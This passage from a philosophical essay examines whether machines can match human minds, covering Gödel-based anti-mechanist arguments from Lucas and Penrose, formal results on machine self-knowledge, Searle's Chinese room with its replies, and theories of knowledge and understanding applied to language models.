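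The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another attempt to show that people have limits like those of machines. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, yet everyone else can see that it is true, and nobody would conclude that they reason better than he does. The parallel is imperfect because a Gödel sentence is an ordinary statement about numbers and does not mention the machine by name. Still, the example shows that being unable to assert one specially constructed truth need not be a sign of general weakness.

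### Adding the missing sentence

A mechanist could also give the machine its Gödel sentence as a new axiom. The enlarged machine then has a new Gödel sentence, which the mechanist can add too. Finding these sentences is a routine procedure, so she could program the machine to keep adding them forever.

Lucas points out that a machine that adds the whole infinite series is still incomplete. It follows a finite program, so it corresponds to a formal system with a Gödel sentence outside the series. The mechanist can add that sentence and start a second series, then a third, and eventually a series of series. Mathematicians label these stages with transfinite ordinals, which continue the counting numbers beyond infinity. Lucas says that at each stage the mind can see the truth of a Gödel sentence that the machine can't prove.

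The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter questions whether people can keep adding new Gödel sentences to a system indefinitely. By a theorem of Church and Kleene, no program can name all the ordinals that this process needs. Someone must occasionally invent a new way of naming them, and Hofstadter thinks that people might run out of ideas too. Lucas replies that this assumes what Hofstadter has to prove, that minds have the same limits as machines. He adds that the mechanist has to invent the names, while the mind only has to go one step further than the machine.

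That last step is easy only for someone who knows that the machine's system is consistent. At high stages, knowing this requires recognising that a complicated notation names an ordinal, which may be very hard. Turing studied such series in 1939 and concluded that this recognition requires intuition. Gödel thought that the mind's ability to keep finding new ordinals and axioms counted against mechanism, but nobody has shown that the ability is unlimited.

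I. J. Good and Judson Webb put the point as a dilemma. If Lucas has a definite method for beating every machine, someone can program a machine to use it. If he has no such method, he cannot prove that he would always win. Lucas accepts that he cannot prove this to a determined mechanist, but he says that people can understand the argument well enough to see that they could keep adapting it without a rule. Perhaps they can, but a feeling of being able to continue is much weaker evidence than the mathematical proof his 1961 paper seemed to offer.

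### Gödel's weaker conclusion

Gödel himself claimed less. In a lecture in 1951 he concluded that at least one of two things is true:

- the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics;
- there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve.

The problems he had in mind are Diophantine problems, which concern whether equations have solutions in whole numbers.

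Koellner sets out the reasoning with three collections of statements. *T* contains the true statements of arithmetic, *K* those that the idealised mind can prove, and *F* those that a particular machine can prove. He assumes that the mind proves only truths, so everything in *K* is in *T*.

1. Suppose that some machine matches the mind, so that *F* = *K*.
2. Then the machine proves only truths, so it is consistent.
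3. By the second incompleteness theorem, the true statement that it is consistent is not in *F*.
4. Since *F* = *K*, the mind cannot prove this statement either. It cannot disprove it, because it proves only truths.

So if a machine matches the idealised mind, there are some truths that humans cannot prove. Gödel called his disjunction a "mathematically established fact". Logicians generally accept it, provided the notion of an idealised mind that proves only truths makes sense. Koellner doubts that this notion is clear enough, though he proves the disjunction in a formal system that presupposes the notion.

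Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine. He thought that human reason would be irrational if it asked questions that it could never answer. But he recognised that this was a philosophical conviction that his theorems did not prove. The theorems are compatible with a machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition, as long as people either do not know its exact program or do not know that it works correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a wide consensus that attempts to rule out such a machine with Gödel's theorems fail.

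Nobody has shown that there are humanly unsolvable problems either, and it is hard to do so by example. To show that a particular statement is true but beyond human proof, someone would have to show that it is true, which would be a human proof. One could still argue indirectly that such truths exist, by finding independent evidence that the mind is equivalent to a machine.

That evidence, if found, would not threaten parity, because people and machines would miss the same truths. Parity would be threatened only if the mind surpassed every machine, and even then the result would concern an idealised mind and machines equivalent to Turing's. According to Koellner, Gödel hoped that solving the paradoxes about truth, such as the liar who says that he is lying, would one day yield a proof that the mind is not a machine. Penrose's second argument, from 1994, can be read as an attempt at such a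 proof.

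## What a machine can know about itself

Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that a person might be a machine and be unable to find out which one. Logicians have since worked out when this is possible by writing down rules for what an idealised mathematician can know and checking which claims about machines are compatible with those rules. The same method helps assess Penrose's second argument against mechanism, in which he supposes that he is a machine and tries to derive a contradiction.

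### Arithmetic with a symbol for knowability

Epistemic arithmetic is Peano arithmetic with an extra symbol, K. If φ is a statement, Kφ means that the idealised mathematician can come to know φ by correct reasoning of any kind, including reasoning that goes beyond the axioms of Peano arithmetic. For example, mathematicians know Fermat's last theorem because Andrew Wiles proved it. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) lists whether Peano arithmetic proves the theorem as an open question.

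K obeys four rules:

1. If φ is a truth of pure logic, then Kφ.
2. If K(φ → ψ) and Kφ, then Kψ. Whatever follows from knowable statements is knowable.
3. If Kφ, then φ. Only truths are knowable.
4. If Kφ, then KKφ. If something is knowable, it is also knowable that it is knowable.

The mathematician can also know the axioms of arithmetic and the four rules themselves. In particular, she can know that whatever she can know is true.

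*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* tests the arguments of Lucas and Penrose under these generous assumptions. An argument that fails under them will also fail under weaker ones.

### Three versions of mechanism

Suppose that someone numbers all the programs that generate statements of arithmetic. Let "K = Mₑ" mean that program number *e* generates exactly the statements of arithmetic that the mathematician can know. The logician William Reinhardt distinguished three versions of mechanism, which differ only in where they place an extra K:

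| Thesis | In symbols | In words | With the rules for K |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak | ∃*e* (K = Mₑ) | some program generates exactly what she can know | consistent |
| strong | K ∃*e* (K = Mₑ) | she can know that some program does | consistent |
| super strong | ∃*e* K (K = Mₑ) | there is a particular program that she can know does | contradictory |

The strong and super strong theses are easy to confuse. Someone who runs a fair raffle knows that some ticket will win, but not which one.

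Reinhardt refuted the super strong thesis in 1985. Suppose the mathematician can know that program 17 generates exactly what she can know. Then:

1. She can know that whatever she can know is true.
2. So she can know that whatever program 17 generates is true.
3. So she can know that program 17 never generates a contradiction.
4. Since program 17 generates everything she can know about arithmetic, it generates the statement that it is consistent.
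5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent program of this kind does that. But program 17 generates only truths, so it is consistent, which is a contradiction.

Reinhardt also proved that the weak thesis is consistent with the rules. He conjectured that the strong thesis is too, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000, using theorems about transfinite ordinals. So a mathematician who satisfies all the rules can know that she is a machine, in the sense that some program has the same output as she does, but she cannot know which machine she is. These proofs don't establish that anyone is a machine, only that nobody can refute mechanism from the rules for K and the axioms of arithmetic, even with the usual principles about truth added.

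No mechanical test would always work if she tried to find her program by testing candidates one at a time. Cheng points to Rice's theorem, which is related to the halting problem and implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether it generates exactly her knowledge.

Gödel said in his 1951 lecture that if the human mind were equivalent to a finite machine, that machine would be "unable to completely understand its own functioning", and people would mistake this inability for a sign that their minds have no limits. He ruled out only mathematical certainty. A neuroscientist could still have excellent experimental evidence that a certain program matches her own reasoning, just as she does that her heart is a pump. The refutation of the super strong thesis doesn't apply to such evidence, because it isn't a proof.

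### Alexander's machine

The refutation begins with the mathematician's knowledge that whatever she can know is true. Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, shows what happens without this assumption. He constructs a machine that knows exactly which program it is. Everything it knows is true, but it does not know this general fact about itself. (A machine "knows" a statement here if the statement is among those that K covers. Whether this is real knowledge is another matter.)

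For each number *n*, Alexander writes down a list of axioms. The list contains the axioms of arithmetic, the rules about logic, inference and self-reflection, the claim "I know exactly what program *n* generates", and the claim that each item on the list is knowable. Some program generates all the consequences of each list. For most values of *n*, that program has a different output from program *n*, so the claim about program *n* is false.

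But a theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that the two outputs are the same for some *n*, which makes the claim true for that *n*. (The same theorem guarantees that some program prints its own text.) A machine that knows all the consequences of the list therefore knows its own code, and Alexander proves that all these consequences are true.

A machine that knows only truths can know its exact code or know that it knows only truths, but not both.

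### Penrose supposes that he is a machine

Penrose's first argument showed at most that mathematicians don't use an algorithm that they know to be sound. His second, which appeared in 1994, is meant to exclude an unknown algorithm as well. Penrose restated it two years later in a reply to his critics. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F, a formal system that generates exactly the statements I can know.
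2. Whatever I can know is true, so F generates only truths.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. Since I am supposing that I am F, F′ also generates only truths.
4. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ does not generate it.
5. I have now established that if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. So I can know this conditional, and since I am F, F generates it.
6. But F′ includes F and has "I am F" as an axiom, so it can combine this axiom with the conditional and generate its own Gödel sentence. This contradicts step 4.

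Penrose concludes that he is not F. Since F could have been any formal system, he is not equivalent to any machine.

The standard objection to Lucas was that he could not know that a given machine is consistent. Penrose does not claim to know this, but infers it from the supposition that he is the machine and the assumption that he can know only truths. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, notes that the argument would be much simpler if we could know that F captures our reasoning, since we know that we are sound and would therefore know that F is sound. But the simpler argument refutes only the super strong thesis, so Penrose needs the longer one to rule out a system that we cannot identify.

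### A sentence that nobody can know

The longer argument relies on the principles that whatever I can know is true and that I can know whatever I have proved. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the early 1960s that these principles, though each seems obvious, together lead to a contradiction if they apply to every sentence, including sentences about what I can know.

Consider a sentence N that is true exactly when I cannot know N. If I can know N, then N is true, so I cannot know it. This is a contradiction, so I cannot know N. But then N is true, and I have just proved it, so I can know N after all.

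Gödel's sentence G causes no such trouble because it concerns proof in one particular system. A consistent system of the relevant kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so it can't complete the corresponding reasoning. Epistemic arithmetic also avoids the contradiction, because its grammar does not allow a sentence like N. But that grammar is too restrictive for Penrose, because "I am F" covers every sentence I can know, including some about what I can know. He needs a theory that permits such sentences without leading to paradox.

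### Koellner's analysis

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests Penrose's argument in a theory called DTK. DTK combines rules for K with the logician Solomon Feferman's theory of truth, which separates determinate sentences from indeterminate ones. All statements of arithmetic are determinate, while the liar sentence, which is true exactly when it is not true, is indeterminate. A person who has established a sentence may conclude that it is true, or that she can know it, only if the sentence is determinate. This restriction blocks the contradiction about N.

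DTK also blocks Penrose's argument. The sentence "I am F" covers all sentences, including indeterminate ones, so it is itself indeterminate. Penrose treats it as true in step 3 and claims in step 5 to know a conditional that contains it, but DTK permits neither move.

Koellner proves that Gödel's disjunction holds in DTK, but that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of it. The theory thus leaves open whether a machine could match the idealised mind, and whether some mathematical truths are beyond human proof. Strengthening the rules for K does not settle these questions, and he gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would settle them either. If both questions have definite answers, he says, they are "about as good examples of 'absolutely undecidable' propositions as one might find".

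### Stern's search for a consistent version

Penrose's argument might succeed in a theory other than DTK. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, however, Stern concludes that it succeeds in no consistent theory of truth and knowability, at least if the argument is formalised in a straightforward way.

The trouble begins in step 3. The system F′ contains "I am F" and everything that follows from it together with F. To show that F′ generates only truths, Penrose needs three assumptions about truth:

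- if a statement holds, it is true;
- whatever follows from true statements is true;
- a statement of arithmetic is true only if it holds.

These assumptions contradict each other if they apply to every sentence. Let L be the liar sentence, which holds exactly when L is not true. If L were not true, it would hold, so by the first assumption it would be true. So L must be true. But then L doesn't hold, so its negation holds, and by the first assumption the negation is also true. Since everything follows from a contradiction, by the second assumption "0 = 1" is true, and by the third 0 really equals 1.

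Stern also tries applying the principles only to sentences that don't contain the word "true", but they are still contradictory, this time because of the sentence N. He concludes that Penrose relies on a naive idea of truth or provability that nobody can make consistent. He doesn't claim to have ruled out every other argument against mechanism.

Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?*, uses the Kripke–Feferman theory of truth, in which some theorems of classical logic are not true. One is "L or not L", where L is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". Calling "L or not L" true leads to a contradiction in this theory, but any machine that uses classical logic generates it. If such a machine generated exactly what people can know, people could know "L or not L", and it would have to be true because only truths can be known. So in this theory, no machine that uses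 classical logic can generate exactly what people can know.

Stern is not convinced, because the result depends on an odd feature of the theory, which implies that all systems of classical logic prove something untrue. Even if one accepts the theory, the result hardly shows that minds are superior, since the machine fails to match the mind by generating a sentence that the mind does not.

### Corradini and Galvan's dissent

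Antonella Corradini and Sergio Galvan think that Koellner dismisses Penrose too quickly. In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022), they point out that one can read "I am F" more narrowly, to mean that F generates exactly the statements *of arithmetic* that I can know. Read this way, the sentence is determinate, so steps 3 and 5 become legitimate.

On this reading, the argument no longer ends in a contradiction. It shows that if F matches people in arithmetic, people can know some statement outside arithmetic that F does not generate. The conditional in step 5 seems to be an example, since it mentions what I can know and so is not purely about numbers. Corradini and Galvan agree that a machine may match people in arithmetic, but they hold that it can't match them in everything, and conclude that human knowledge can't be reduced to computation.

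If Corradini and Galvan's proof is correct, it applies to anyone who satisfies the principles of DTK, so no machine's entire output could satisfy them. But a defender of mechanism can accept this and deny that people satisfy the principles. Corradini and Galvan themselves discuss how idealised DTK is. Someone would have to show that people have this idealised kind of knowledge before applying the theorem to them.

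Even if the mind differed from every machine, that would not make it better. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, stress that a machine might generate statements of arithmetic that no human could know. They argue that people could not know such a machine to be consistent. Their proof assumes that a consistent system proves only truths of arithmetic, which is not always so. For example, by Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic stays consistent when one adds the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

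A similar conclusion does hold for truth. People can't know that everything a machine generates is true if its arithmetic exceeds everything they could ever know. If they did know this, they could infer the truth of any statement they saw it generate, so none of its statements would be beyond human knowledge. They might still trust it because of its record, much as patients trust surgeons whose reasoning they can't follow.

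### The same limits for people and machines

The rules of epistemic arithmetic don't depend on whether the knower is a human or a machine. If a human mathematician and an artificial one both satisfied the rules, neither could know with certainty which program matched its own knowledge. A critic of parity therefore can't count this limit as a defect of machines alone. The critic could reply that no program matches the human mathematician's knowledge, but this would need a separate argument, because the rules are consistent with such a program existing.

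One mathematician, human or machine, can know things about another that the other can't know about itself. If a person knows that a certain program generates only truths, she knows that it is consistent, which the program cannot prove. Likewise, if human mathematical ability were equivalent to some program, and a machine knew what that program was and that it generated only truths, the machine would know a truth that humans could not prove.

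Alexander reports that there can be a ranking of machines in which each knows the exact code of all the others and knows that those below it know only truths. But two machines can't know each other's code and also each know that the other is truthful. If A and B did, B would know that A's program is consistent. A could confirm by calculation that B's program generates this statement. Since A knows that B is truthful, A would then know that its own program is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

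### How real mathematicians differ from ideal ones

These results describe knowers who are very unlike people. Chess players know the rules, which determine whether White can force a win, but no one has worked out the answer. It still counts as knowable by the idealised mathematician because there are only finitely many positions. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* compares the debate to Kafka's castle, where everything proceeds rationally once one accepts an implausible starting situation. Stern doubts that anyone can say anything interesting and coherent about what is provable in this absolute sense.

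Real machines are equally far from the ideal. A trained network runs on limited hardware and makes mistakes. In one respect, it is better placed than a person to know itself, because engineers can give it a file of all its weights, while nobody has a complete description of her own brain. The network would then be somewhat like Alexander's machine, which has its own code but no assurance that it is always right, although Alexander's machine makes no mistakes.

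Allowing for mistakes also removes the conflict between knowing one's program and trusting it. The refutation of the super strong thesis applies only to a mathematician who is certain that she never goes wrong. A mathematician can believe that she is program 17, and that program 17 is usually right about arithmetic, without contradicting anything Gödel proved. She can't conclude that program 17 is consistent, because a reasoner who is usually right may still contradict herself sometimes. Human mathematicians are in much the same position, and they deal with it by checking one another's proofs, which machines can do too.

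## Whether a program can understand and know

The logicians' symbol K could apply to the output of a printer that happened to print only truths, so it does not capture ordinary knowledge. To show that a machine really knows or understands anything, a defender of parity needs the fourth of the five premises, that running the right computation gives a machine the capability itself. The best-known argument against that premise is based on imagining what it would be like to run the computation by hand.

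### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked the idea that a computer could understand language just by running a program. As Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, tells the story, Searle was preparing to visit an AI laboratory at Yale. Researchers there said that their programs understood simple stories. Given the story of Jack and Jill, for example, such a program could answer that Jack went up the hill to fetch water. Searle's argument goes as follows:

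1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a rule book in English.
2. People outside pass him three stacks of paper covered with Chinese writing, which he sees only as squiggles.
3. The rules specify how to match the squiggles by their shapes and which ones to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the stacks contain background information, a story and questions about the story, and he is handing back answers.
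5. The rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.
6. He still does not understand a word of Chinese.
7. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either.

Searle meant the argument to cover any program. It applies to a neural network too, because he could do the network's arithmetic with a pencil.

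Searle later put the point more formally. Programs work on syntax, the shapes and order of symbols, while minds have semantics, meaning their thoughts are about things. If syntax is not enough for semantics, a program is not enough for a mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the narrow conclusion is that a program may make a computer appear to understand language but does not make it understand. The broad conclusion is that human minds are not computational systems.

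Neither conclusion counts against performance parity, because Searle assumed that the room's answers are perfect. He considered the brain a machine, and he held that anything with the same causal powers as a brain could have a mind, even if it was not alive. He denied only that running a program could by itself supply those powers.

### Who or what understands Chinese?

Researchers at Berkeley replied that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

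McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, compares this case to Jekyll and Hyde. The man is Mr Hyde, who understands no Chinese, and the process he carries out is Dr Jekyll, who may understand it if certain other conditions hold. McCarthy's *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990) adds that the man with the memorised rules would be running an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program. Computers often do this, and nobody expects an interpreter that runs a chess program to be able to play chess by itself.

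McCarthy's reply exposes a gap in the argument. Although the man does not understand Chinese, a process he carries out might. But the reply does not show that the process understands it. Searle complained that his opponents simply insisted that the system must understand.

Picturing a man with a rule book may also mislead us about what such a process would be like. Suppose producing one symbol takes a trillion simple steps, a plausible figure for a large language model. At one step a second, the man would need more than 30,000 years for each symbol. When most people sense that there is nobody in the room but the man, it is probably because they are imagining something much simpler. Searle can fairly respond that doing the same thing faster would not turn squiggles into meanings. But then his case depends on the principle about syntax and semantics, and the story adds little support.

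### Connecting symbols to the world

In the robot reply, the program controls a robot with a camera and moving limbs, so its symbols have some connection to the things they stand for. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols would now come from the camera and others would move the legs, but he would not know this and would understand no more than before. He added that people who make this reply concede his point that thinking takes more than manipulating symbols.

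The underlying difficulty is explaining how symbols can mean something to the machine itself, and not only to its users. The psychologist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry would lead only to other entries, so the learner would never connect a word to the thing it refers to.

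A robot that could pick out horses, and whose use of the word "horse" depended on what it saw, would have a connection between the word and horses that the dictionary lacks. The fact that the man inside is unaware of this connection proves little, for the reason McCarthy gave. A defender of parity can accept Searle's claim that the connection adds something beyond computation, because parity is about artificial systems, which can have cameras.

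A system trained only on text might have a less direct connection to the things its words refer to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam remarked in 1975 that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because other English speakers could tell them apart. A language model's words may refer to things in the same way, through the people who wrote its training text. But Putnam could have asked a botanist to show him an elm, and he had seen many other trees. Someone who had never perceived anything would have to rely on other people for the meaning of every word.

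### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

A third reply supposes that the program simulates every neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle answered by replacing the man's papers with a network of water pipes. The man turns valves to match the firing of the speaker's neurons, and Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He held that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce meaning, though he did not say what this power consists in.

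Chalmers argues that the right causal organisation is enough for understanding if it is detailed enough. A system's causal organisation is the way its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. He imagines a tiny demon replacing one neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. The demon receives and sends the same signals as the neuron did, so her behaviour does not change. More demons replace more neurons until none are left. Then the demons leave one by one, each handing its work to a neighbour and recording its current state on a slip of paper. In the end a single demon runs around inside the skull updating billions of slips according to rules, very much like the man in the Chinese room.

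If the woman understood Chinese and the final system does not, her understanding must have either vanished when one particular neuron was replaced or faded gradually while she went on saying, and apparently believing, that she understood as well as ever. Chalmers, who is concerned mainly with conscious experience, finds both implausible. Searle was willing to accept something like the second. He imagined a patient whose experience shrinks as surgeons replace parts of his brain with chips, while his mouth goes on saying that all is well.

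Searle's patient is logically possible, but believing in him means accepting that a person's reports about their own mind could completely stop matching the facts without any change in how their brain is organised. This supports the fourth premise fairly well for a faithful emulation of a brain, much less for a language model, which is organised differently, and not at all for Block's giant table of conversations.

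Chalmers also replies to the formal version of Searle's argument with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The mistake is to confuse a written recipe with the process of carrying it out, and a running program is likewise a physical process with causes and effects. Searle could point out that a recipe specifies flour and butter, while a program can run on anything that changes in the right pattern. The parody therefore works only if understanding depends on pattern and not on material.

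### Storms and sums

Searle supported his view that the material matters by pointing out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to get them wet. The usual reply is that a simulated calculation is a real calculation. If a program that simulates a pocket calculator displays the correct total, a shopkeeper can use it just as he would use the total from a physical calculator.

Searle did not have to concede even that computers calculate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view he called weak AI treats a computer's calculating as only "as-if" calculating. The marks on Turing's tape stand for eleven and twelve only because people read them that way. Still, the total is correct and the shopkeeper can use it, whether or not we call what the machine did calculating.

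A storm differs from a sum in what it takes to produce a real one. Rain has to get things wet, while a total only has to be right. The same question sorts epistemic capabilities:

| Capability | What the real thing requires | Is computation enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating, proving | a correct result, reached by valid steps | yes |
| Predicting | a forecast that fits what happens | yes, given information about the world |
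| Experimenting | a change in real materials | no, but a computer can control real instruments |
| Vouching for a claim | a speaker who answers for it to others | no, because other people have to play their part |
| Knowing, understanding | disputed | depends on the theory |

A simulated experiment, like a simulated storm, lacks the physical effects of a real one. A simulated drug trial cures nobody, and if the simulation is wrong about the drug, rerunning it will not reveal the error. Connecting the computer to a laboratory solves this problem, and doing so does not require settling whether computers have minds.

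### Knowledge from a reliable process

Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a justified belief can be true by luck. For example, a woman who glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a justified true belief about the time, but she does not know the time.

Many philosophers responded by looking at where beliefs come from. According to reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer need not be able to describe or defend the process. This explains how a toddler can know there is a dog in the room.

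A machine could satisfy this theory if it had beliefs and formed them reliably. Researchers can measure reliability, but they have to decide which process to measure. Suppose a model correctly answers 98 per cent of questions about capital cities and 60 per cent of questions about medieval bishops. Its statement that Lima is the capital of Peru comes from a very reliable process if the process is defined as answering questions about capitals, but from a less reliable one if it is defined as answering questions in general. The same problem arises for people, so it gives no special reason to deny that machines have knowledge.

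Belief is the harder requirement. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief if it has the right causes and effects, meaning that evidence changes it, it combines with other beliefs, and it guides action together with goals. In 2024 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued that language models represent the world according to several leading theories of representation. They found the evidence inconclusive on whether the models also have the dispositions to act that belief requires.

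A program can learn from a body of text without believing what is in it. Brette points out in *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult* that a large body of text may contain both a claim and its contradiction, so nobody could know everything it states. A historian who reads two conflicting chronicles has to decide which to believe. A model that told one user that a bridge was closed and then sent the next user over it would not have a settled belief about the bridge. If it planned every route around the bridge until it received news of the reopening, and then changed its routes, a functionalist would have good grounds to say that it had believed the bridge was closed. Someone who agrees with Searle would say that it had only acted as if it believed this.

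### Reasons and responsibility

Other philosophers think that reliability is not enough for knowledge. In 1990 Keith Lehrer imagined Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon has secretly put a tiny thermometer and computer in his head. The device gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature, which he accepts without asking where they come from. He believes that it is 104 degrees, and he is right. Lehrer denied that Truetemp knows this, because he has no idea why he should trust the thought.

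On this view, a knower must have reasons she can grasp. A machine can print reasons that have nothing to do with how it reached its answer. People have this fault too, and both can be tested in a similar way, by changing the supposed reason and seeing whether the answer changes. If a diagnostic program lists a blood test as a reason for its diagnosis, changing the test result should often change the diagnosis. A program that passed many such tests would be using its reasons. Whether it also grasped them depends on what understanding is.

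A stricter view ties knowledge to responsibility. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that asserting something means committing oneself to defending it and licensing others to rely on it. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that language models lack this responsibility. A model faces no consequences for its mistakes, and it can defend a judgement only by generating more plausible text.

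Programmers could build a system that keeps a public record of its assertions, withdraws those that others refute and warns everyone who relied on them. But standing behind a claim also requires other people to treat the speaker as answerable, and today they would turn to the company that runs the system. If knowledge requires this standing, no computation is enough by itself for knowledge. An artificial system might still gain that standing, as children gradually do when adults begin to hold them to their word.

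None of this affects how often a machine is right. An adviser who is accountable to nobody can be as accurate as one with a reputation to lose. But a scientific community might correct fewer errors if nobody were accountable for them.

### Understanding as an ability

Someone can use Newton's theory, but not a tide table, to work out what the tides would be like if the moon were twice as far away. The moon's power to raise tides falls with the cube of its distance, so it would drop to an eighth. The sun now has a little under half the moon's effect, so it would become the stronger of the two, and high water would come at roughly the same times every day. Someone who can work this out understands the tides in a way that a person using a table doesn't have to.

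Many philosophers think understanding is largely an ability. A person who understands why something happens can explain it in her own words, apply the explanation to a new case and say what would have happened if things had been different. Pearl's ladder of causation, which Bishop describes, has three levels of questions. The lowest level covers what goes with what, such as whether people who buy toothpaste also buy floss. The second covers what will happen if one does something, such as taking an aspirin for a headache. The highest covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

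If understanding is this ability, a machine that answers such questions as well as humans do also understands as well as they do, as long as it can handle new questions and has not simply stored the answers. Pearl thinks a machine with the right causal model could do this.

Bishop disagrees that it would then understand. Suppose someone tells the man in the room a joke in Chinese. By following the rules, he may hand back the right response, but he will not get the joke or find it funny. Bishop takes this to show that understanding has a conscious side that no rule book provides, and quotes Harnad's view that it feels like something to know or believe.

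People do sometimes suddenly feel that they see the point. But understanding cannot consist in having that feeling at every moment, because a physicist in dreamless sleep still understands the tides. The feeling is also unreliable. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people rated their understanding of things such as zips and flush toilets much lower after trying to explain how they work. Trying to explain was a better guide to what they understood than the feeling was. One could still insist that only a being capable of such feelings can really understand. Whether a machine could be such a being then depends on what produces consciousness.

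### Consciousness in a milometer

Bishop argues that computation cannot produce consciousness. He relies on the Chinese room, Penrose's argument from Gödel (which has the weaknesses already described), and an argument of his own that he calls Dancing with Pixies.

Bishop's argument begins with a machine of Turing's that cycles through three states, Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃. A car's milometer can match this sequence if 0 stands for Q₁, 1 for Q₂, 2 for Q₃, 3 for Q₁ again, and so on. The machine can also have a brake that holds it in its current state. If we know that the brake was on for the first tick and off afterwards, the machine's states were Q₁, Q₁, Q₂, Q₃. The milometer can match this too, if 0 and 1 both stand for Q₁, 2 for Q₂ and 3 for Q₃. Real computers also have finitely many states, so the same method works for any stretch of any program whose inputs we know. And since a rock is always changing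 in small ways, its successive states can replace the milometer's readings. So if running a conscious program for a minute produces a minute of experience, a rock has that experience too. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that running a program does not produce experience.

Chalmers replies that the rock does not run the program, because a system that runs it must be organised so that it would have gone through other appropriate states if the inputs had been different. The milometer does not meet this condition, since it would have kept counting whatever anyone did to the brake. Bishop has answered that what a machine would have done in other circumstances should make no difference to what it feels now.

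He may be right about conscious feelings, but an ability is largely a matter of what someone would do in other circumstances. A woman can add if she would have given the right total for other numbers too, which the rock would not have done. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that computation can't yield the ability to add, explain or answer "what if" questions.

Bishop also predicts that machines without real understanding will never smoothly transfer knowledge from one field to another, and that chatbots will always be prone to blunders like those of Tay, which Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users taught it to post racist messages. These predictions about performance do not follow from Searle's Chinese room, which by assumption gives perfect answers without understanding. If a lack of understanding necessarily led to bad answers, such a room would be impossible.

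### Decoys and clocks

Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, do make a claim about performance. They repeat the charge that AI systems are decoys that fail careful tests, and they warn psychologists not to use these systems in place of human participants or as theories of how people think. They believe that no trained system will come close to human cognition, but they base this on the Ingenia theorem, whose proof does not support it.

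Their warning about theories is sounder. Besides the comparison with tide tables, they argue that even a match between a model's internals and brain recordings does not show that the model works like the brain. An analogue clock and a digital clock both tell the time, so parts of one will correlate with parts of the other, but their mechanisms are entirely different.

This is a good reason not to infer a human mechanism from human-like behaviour. But the digital clock isn't a decoy, because it really tells the time, even though it has no gears. Van Rooij and Guest accept that different mechanisms can carry out the same computation, and they accuse their opponents of forgetting this. Yet the principle helps those opponents in one respect, since a machine that works very differently from a brain might still have the same capability. To show that it doesn't, a critic has to find something the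 machine can't do, or defend a theory on which knowing requires a particular mechanism.

### Seven differences from human judgement

Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare the two mechanisms in detail. They divide human judgement into seven stages and find a "fault line" at each, where a language model does something different:

- people perceive a situation, while a model receives text;
- people pick out objects and intentions in it, while a model splits strings into tokens;
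- people draw on lived experience, and a model on statistical associations;
- emotions and goals direct human thinking, while a model has no aims of its own;
- people reason about causes, and a model relies on correlations;
- people notice that they are unsure and can withhold judgement, while a model has to produce something;
- human judgements express values and carry consequences for the person who makes them.

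All seven rest on a description of text generation as a random walk. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one accordingly, and nothing in this procedure separates true continuations from false ones. The description is accurate, but it leaves out how the model computes the probabilities. To give a high probability to the correct digits after "34957 plus 70764 equals", and to do so for any two numbers of that length, a network has to do something equivalent to adding. A transformer that writes intermediate steps can carry out any computation, so calling its output a random walk does not limit what it can compute between tokens.

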